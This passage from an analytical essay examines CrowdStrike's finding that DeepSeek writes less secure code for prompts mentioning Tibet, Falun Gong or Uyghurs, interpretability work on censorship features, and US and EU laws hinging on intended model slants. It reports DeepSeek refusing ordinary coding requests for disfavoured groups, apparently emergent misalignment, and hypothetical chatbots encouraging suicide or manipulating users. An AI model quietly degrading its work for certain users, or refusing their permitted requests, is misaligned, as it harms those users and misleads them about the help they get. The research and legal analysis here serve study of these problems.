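Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. It was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers.

DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2 percent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is about 43 percent, or 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs.

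CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code. Uren suspected the company of picking its most extreme result, because it gave no figures for most of the other prompts. A rough calculation supports this suspicion. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent and the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance would produce three or four such gaps, some in the opposite direction. CrowdStrike does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

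The baseline also matters, because mentioning Tibet may have had no effect if DeepSeek also writes worse code for industrial control systems elsewhere. CrowdStrike gives no rate of insecure code for such a system without a location. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports a baseline of about 23 percent in CrowdStrike's earlier results, and the company's November post does not explain why the baseline changed.

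The refusals are better evidence of a political effect. DeepSeek's model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or other outside filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself. DeepSeek therefore seems to have censored at least some subjects through training.

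### Competing explanations and a failed replication

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is a form of emergent misalignment: training the model to follow the Party's positions also taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which made it behave badly in other tasks. On this account, the insecure code was an emergent tendency caused by designed political training.

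Uren reports that US congressman Darin LaHood took the research to show that the Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" to undermine national security. CrowdStrike's results don't support so strong a conclusion. Its earlier tests also found nearly twice as many flaws as usual in code written for the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Governments around the world oppose that group, so the model may write worse code for anyone it has learned to associate with danger.

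A third explanation, which The Decoder mentions, is that DeepSeek had fewer good examples of programming from places such as Tibet. Researchers could separate these explanations in several ways:

- They could compare Tibet with remote places that are not sensitive in China, such as Greenland. If code for Greenland is equally poor, a lack of examples is the likelier cause. Taiwan offers the opposite check, because it is sensitive but has a large software industry.
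- They could fine-tune one copy of an open model on the Party's positions and another on neutral answers about the same subjects, with no code in either set. If only the first copy then wrote worse code for Tibet, CrowdStrike's explanation would be plausible.
- DeepSeek could run the same coding tasks on copies of R1 from before and after its political training. This would show whether that training caused the problem in R1 itself.
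- Its training examples and reward records could show whether anybody had rewarded insecure code for particular groups.

Researchers need to confirm the effect before testing its causes. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference from ordinary prompts. They also found no difference when they judged the code with simpler yes-or-no questions, tested general programming ability, or used software to check for known flaws in the code written for 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark.

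This is a useful warning, but it does not refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers for each trigger, a test would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent only about three times in ten, and with 282 answers, about two times in three. In one of the experiments, the judge rated 85 percent of DeepSeek's ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to make them worse. The two researchers had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details they needed to repeat its test exactly.

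A study of American models shows that a large gap can easily appear when researchers compare many groups. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether describing the user changes the code a model writes. In 16,117 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a security checker flagged 48 problems for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for each kind of user. If each group had about the same number of answers, the worst group's rate of problems was 48 percent higher than the neutral prompt's. The researchers still found no systematic pattern. They did not test Chinese models or political triggers, so their result cannot show whether CrowdStrike was wrong about DeepSeek.

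### Looking for censorship inside models

Interpretability researchers have found political refusals in models' internal activity. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) compares a model's activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, and derives a direction from the difference. Pushing the activity one way or the other along that direction, a technique called *steering*, makes the model censor more or less. *Refusal Steering* (2025) applies a similar method to Chinese models and can remove or introduce political refusals without retraining.

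Steering can help rule out missing data as the cause of a refusal. If a model answers correctly once researchers suppress its tendency to refuse, it must have already learned the facts. Pan and Xu could test for missing data only indirectly, by comparing languages.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a *crosscoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes two models at once. Their version keeps some features for Qwen, some for Llama and the rest for both. Its training mainly minimizes

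error in rebuilding Qwen's activity from Qwen's own features and the shared ones + error in rebuilding Llama's activity from Llama's own features and the shared ones.

Features reserved for Qwen cannot help to rebuild Llama's activity, so they tend to capture what is distinctive about Qwen.

One of Qwen's features controlled its alignment with the Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when the researchers suppressed the feature and something like propaganda when they strengthened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect in the other model.

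The Chinese feature appeared in all five trained versions of the crosscoder, and the American one in four. But most of the features that the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers looked for political features because of earlier research. They also found a Communist Party feature in a small DeepSeek model. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B and it may have inherited the feature from there.

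Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data. The Chinese and American features work in much the same way, since each moves answers towards a national point of view. A Chinese regulation requires such answers, while no known rule or company document calls for the American slant in Llama's, which could easily have come from American text on the web. Someone who examined only the two networks could not tell which developer was subject to a requirement.

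## Laws and rules that turn on whether a slant was intended

Some American rules now depend on whether someone intended a model's slant. A Texas statute bans building or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate. An executive order bars developers who sell to the federal government from deliberately putting partisan judgments into their models. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has proposed treating undisclosed steering as deception. These rules differ in what a person must have intended. Rules in Colorado and the European Union can also cover unintended effects.

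### Texas's ban on intentional discrimination

The broad stated purpose of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* includes protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" of AI, but its ban on discrimination requires intent. The text in the state code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent.

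Because of the words "by itself", the state's attorney general could still use a large gap in outcomes alongside other evidence, such as a revealing email or an odd sequence of decisions, as plaintiffs do in disparate treatment cases. The act's protected traits include race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability, but not political opinion. A political slant therefore matters under this provision mainly if it also harms a protected group, such as a religious group.

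The act's rule on manipulation also depends on intent. It bans developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. If a chatbot learned from thumbs-up clicks to encourage a user's plan for suicide, its developer would not break this provision unless the developer had aimed at that result.

Only the attorney general can sue, and an investigation starts with a consumer's complaint. The attorney general can then demand a description of the system's purpose and training data, the measures the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations and other relevant documents. A company that receives notice of a violation has 60 days to correct it. If it does so and documents the change, the state cannot sue, even if the company discriminated on purpose. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have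 corrected to $200,000 for one it could not.

### Rules for selling to the US government

The White House's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. A vendor can therefore sell a model with such judgments built in if it discloses them, for example by sharing the system prompt.

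Other parts of the order do not mention intent. They require models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A model that picked up a lean from web text is arguably not neutral, even though nobody encoded it. An agency that wanted to end a contract could rely on the neutrality requirement, and the vendor would cite the word "intentionally" in response.

It is also unclear what a developer must have intended. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the US Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. The order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. But the developer's designed objective could have been varied pictures of people in general, with inaccurate pictures of Vikings as an unintended side effect.

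Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, and his memo, numbered M-26-04, sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guides for users and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

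- system prompts, content filters and any training steps that affect factual accuracy
- the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one
- controls that a reseller added to another company's model

Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

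These disclosures would have exposed the instructions in Grok's prompts if the vendor had handed over all of them. They are less useful for finding a slant that came from training. The memo does not specifically mention instructions to raters or reward scores, the kind of record OpenAI used to trace its models' references to goblins. The memo's list is illustrative, so an agency could still ask for these records.

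### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on how this applies to AI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, under which companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect.

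*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a company misleads consumers if it designs its AI system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective" without clearly disclosing that objective. According to the paper, AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best output that technology and resources allow, and consumers rely on this and seldom check the answers.

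According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, do not by themselves violate Section 5 under the proposal, because the FTC attributes them to limits of technology and resources, not to design decisions.

The FTC would have to show that a company made a deliberate design choice, but not that it had a bad motive. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, confirms that motive is irrelevant under settled deception law. The law therefore treats a company that slants its answers to satisfy a regulator the same as one that does so out of conviction. Texas, however, requires a purpose to discriminate, so the reason for the choice can decide a case there.

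As far as public records show, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not final. Its Federal Register entry lists it as proposed and gives no effective date. Comments closed on 31 July, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still called it a proposal on 19 August. Even a final version would describe how the FTC intends to enforce the law but would not itself have the force of law.

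### Rules that reach effects

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act covered unlawful differential impact as well as differential treatment. The act required developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A foreseen side effect could therefore be enough for liability. Colorado postponed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect.

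The FTC still used Colorado's act as its example in July. It argued that such a law pushes companies to suppress accuracy to avoid liability for disparate impact, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. Sayyed replies that a company could obey both by adjusting its system as the state requires and telling users it has done so.

The FTC also assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC, a consumer law organization, rejects that assumption in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition software, which learned mostly from white men's faces and performed worse on other people. Developers who improved the training data reduced both bias and errors. But accuracy would fall if a developer changed a correct answer to make two groups' results match.

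The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator need not prove that anyone wanted the distortion, but the word "purposefully" still makes intention relevant. A company whose chatbot had learned manipulative tactics from user feedback could argue that nobody used them on purpose, although the text is unclear on whether the purpose must be a person's. The chatbot that encouraged suicide would be more likely to fall under this ban than under Texas's. A mild political lean would rarely cause enough harm to qualify.

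### One chatbot under the American rules

Juniper is a hypothetical chatbot. Its developer sells it to the public, to a federal agency that uses it to draft replies to letters, and to a Texas employer that uses it to summarize job applications. Testers give Juniper 400 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one to argue for a tax cut and one to argue against it. They judge the left-wing answer better in 256 pairs, or 64 percent. The employer notices that Juniper writes less enthusiastic summaries of applicants who mention church work. A chatbot with the opposite lean would raise the same legal questions.

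The web text that Juniper learned from may have contained more persuasive left-wing writing. Or the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred left-wing ones. A more representative group of raters might not remove such a lean. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and EFF, quotes David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who point out that even representative raters are likely to pass on the prevailing norms of their society. A third possibility is that the company wrote a policy telling Juniper to treat progressive positions as the consensus, and put it in the system prompt.

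| Source of the lean | Texas's act | The executive order's ban on intentional encoding | The FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | The cooler summaries are not enough. The state needs evidence that someone chose the data in order to disadvantage religious applicants. | There is no breach unless records show that staff chose or filtered the data for its politics. | The lean probably counts as a technical limit, unless staff chose the data to produce it. |
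| **Raters' preferences** | The state needs evidence that the company chose or instructed raters in order to disadvantage religious applicants. | The answer is unclear. Recruitment records and rating instructions could show whether anyone wanted the raters' politics in the model. | The answer is unclear. The FTC needs evidence that the company used the ratings to serve an aim it hid from users. |
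| **Written policy** | The policy helps the state only if it, or other evidence, shows a wish to disadvantage religious applicants. | There is a breach if the policy changed the answers and users could not readily find it. | This is probably deception if the company hid the policy, users expected something else and the difference mattered to them. |

Publishing the policy would bring Juniper within the order's exception and could satisfy the FTC if the notice was prominent enough, but the answers would stay the same. Under Texas law, a policy of favouring progressive positions is not a policy against churchgoers, even if its author could have predicted the effect on them. Colorado's 2024 act could have covered the cooler summaries, whatever caused them, if a reasonable developer would have foreseen the risk.

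The company could look for the source of the lean by testing copies of Juniper from different stages of development. Suppose the left-wing answer is better in 53 percent of pairs before the ratings affect training, in 63 percent afterwards, and in 64 percent once engineers add the policy. Most of the lean would then come from the raters. A change of one percentage point in 400 pairs is well within chance, so the policy might have had no effect, but it would still be the most incriminating document in the company's files.

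Suppose instead that there is no policy, and managers read the test results in March and change nothing. The lean is then a foreseen side effect. Texas law requires more than knowledge, and calling it "encoding" to leave a lean in place is a stretch. The FTC would have to argue that deciding to keep the model was a form of steering. But if the company advertised Juniper as politically neutral after March, it would be knowingly making a false claim. Ordinary deception law covers that, whether the lean came from data, raters or a policy.

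### The baseline objection

Critics of the FTC's proposal argue that it assumes developers start with an unaltered model and then distort it. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a model trained only to predict text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and that further training always involves human judgments about which outputs are better, so the model is not purely factual at any stage.

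ZwillGen adds that many questions have no best answer against which to measure a distortion. For example, it asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford.

The objection also weakens the exception for technical limits. Developers can train a model to guess when it is unsure or to admit that it does not know. More guessing gives users more answers but also more false ones, so the rate of hallucination depends partly on the developer's choice. A developer that prefers confident answers because users enjoy them has made a design decision, yet the FTC's exception might cover the resulting errors.

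Investigators can measure what a particular choice did without finding a neutral model. When The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under different system prompts, the comparison showed what the prompts changed, and nobody had to decide which answers were right. Sayyed makes the related legal point that deception lies in the mismatch between what a company says its product does and what it actually does, not in the design choice itself. He would limit the FTC's theory to claims that someone can check, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint.

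These replies are enough to defend a rule about undisclosed instructions, but not the FTC's test of a "worse output", which requires a standard of quality. Measuring a political lean has a similar problem. Using mirrored requests relies on the assumption that a neutral Juniper would argue both sides equally well. If the evidence on some question strongly favours one side, equally persuasive answers would mislead users. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but has no guidance for developers when the two conflict.

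### What users are entitled to know

The best argument for the FTC's proposal, which does not depend on a baseline, is that someone who asks Juniper about a tax measure before voting would probably want to know if its maker had told it which side to favour. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the FTC's proposal, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when its designers gave it aims materially different from those users expect. In their comment on the proposal, State Attorneys General (2026) say that consumers rely on what companies publicly say about their models.

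The dispute is partly about what consumers expect. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they believe about a model's training. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are also too vague to count as a promise of neutrality. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems normally pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. To show that a particular hidden aim is deceptive, the FTC would need evidence such as consumer surveys.

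There is also little evidence that companies do what the FTC describes. According to BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns a company that overstated what its product could do. Sayyed notes that the claim about secret distortion of facts relies on a single news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

Critics also object that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of improper aims include "equity" and correcting historical injustices, but it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Yet an unexplained refusal also overrides the user's request. Sayyed proposes applying one rule to every hidden aim, requiring evidence that users expected something else and that the difference mattered.

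Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that even a neutral rule would go too far, because it would make a government agency the judge of accuracy. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to print a warning if they put an undisclosed ideology ahead of the facts. They also warn that a future commission could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science. A narrow disclosure rule avoids much of this danger. Anyone could check a notice that the system prompt tells Juniper to treat progressive positions as the consensus, whereas a notice that Juniper is "ideologically biased" would force the company to adopt the government's opinion.

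But a rule about intended aims would leave Juniper's users poorly informed. In the invented test, its answers are 14 points away from an even split, and the policy accounts for at most about one of those points. A notice about the policy would leave out the other 13. Users receive the same slanted answer whether the slant came from a manager or from the raters. ZwillGen proposes using *substantiation* instead, the existing requirement that companies have evidence for their advertising claims. A company that called Juniper neutral would then need tests to support the claim, and the origin of any lean would not matter. However, this requirement would not cover a company that makes no claim about neutrality.

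### The incentive not to look

A rule that punishes only intended slants can make ignorance attractive. Suppose Juniper's developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its summaries disadvantage some protected group. A proper test would cost $50,000 and a correction $200,000. Under a rule about effects, an uncorrected gap has a 50 percent chance of leading to a judgment that costs $2 million. The expected costs are

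without a test: 0.3 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $300,000

with a test: $50,000 + 0.3 × $200,000 = $110,000,

so testing pays. Under a rule about intent, a gap that nobody intended or measured carries little legal risk, and testing only adds expense. A bad result also creates a record that investigators can request. It would not prove intent, but it would make a later decision to keep the system look worse. The developer may still test to keep its customers, but the law gives it little reason to.

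Texas's act removes part of this problem because a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including attempts by its own staff to make the system misbehave. But the act does not require companies to test. The protection also fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional conduct, because a company that set out to discriminate would not need a test to find out. It would be most useful to a company whose employee had slanted a system without permission, as xAI says happened to Grok.

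Federal purchasing rules, however, give vendors some reason to test for bias, because an agency can ask for the results and a vendor with none may lose the sale. But a vendor that expects the request may choose tests it is likely to pass. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they properly document decisions about steering. Such records could clear a developer that did not intend a slant, but they would also be evidence against one that did. Companies can reduce that risk by having lawyers direct the tests, as Workday did when it kept its results from the plaintiffs.

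Rules about effects have the opposite weakness, because they can punish developers for harms they could not have foreseen. Before February 2025, for example, few developers would have predicted that training on insecure code could cause emergent misalignment. A company that discovered this through customer complaints might have taken every precaution then known. Making it pay damages would compensate the people it harmed, but the threat of damages could not have led it to run a test nobody had thought of.

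Colorado's 2024 standard avoided the harshest version of this by covering only known or reasonably foreseeable risks. It also gave developers less reason to stay ignorant, since they could not defend themselves by refusing to run a test that any careful competitor would run. But whether a risk is foreseeable depends partly on what the industry usually checks. If every developer avoided measuring a certain kind of slant, each could argue that a reasonable company would not have found it.

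Lawmakers can also vary the remedy by intent, as employment law does by reserving punitive damages for intentional discrimination. Texas's 60-day correction period would work better in a law based on effects, because it would give developers time to remove a slant they had not foreseen. Under the present act, it mainly helps companies that discriminated on purpose.
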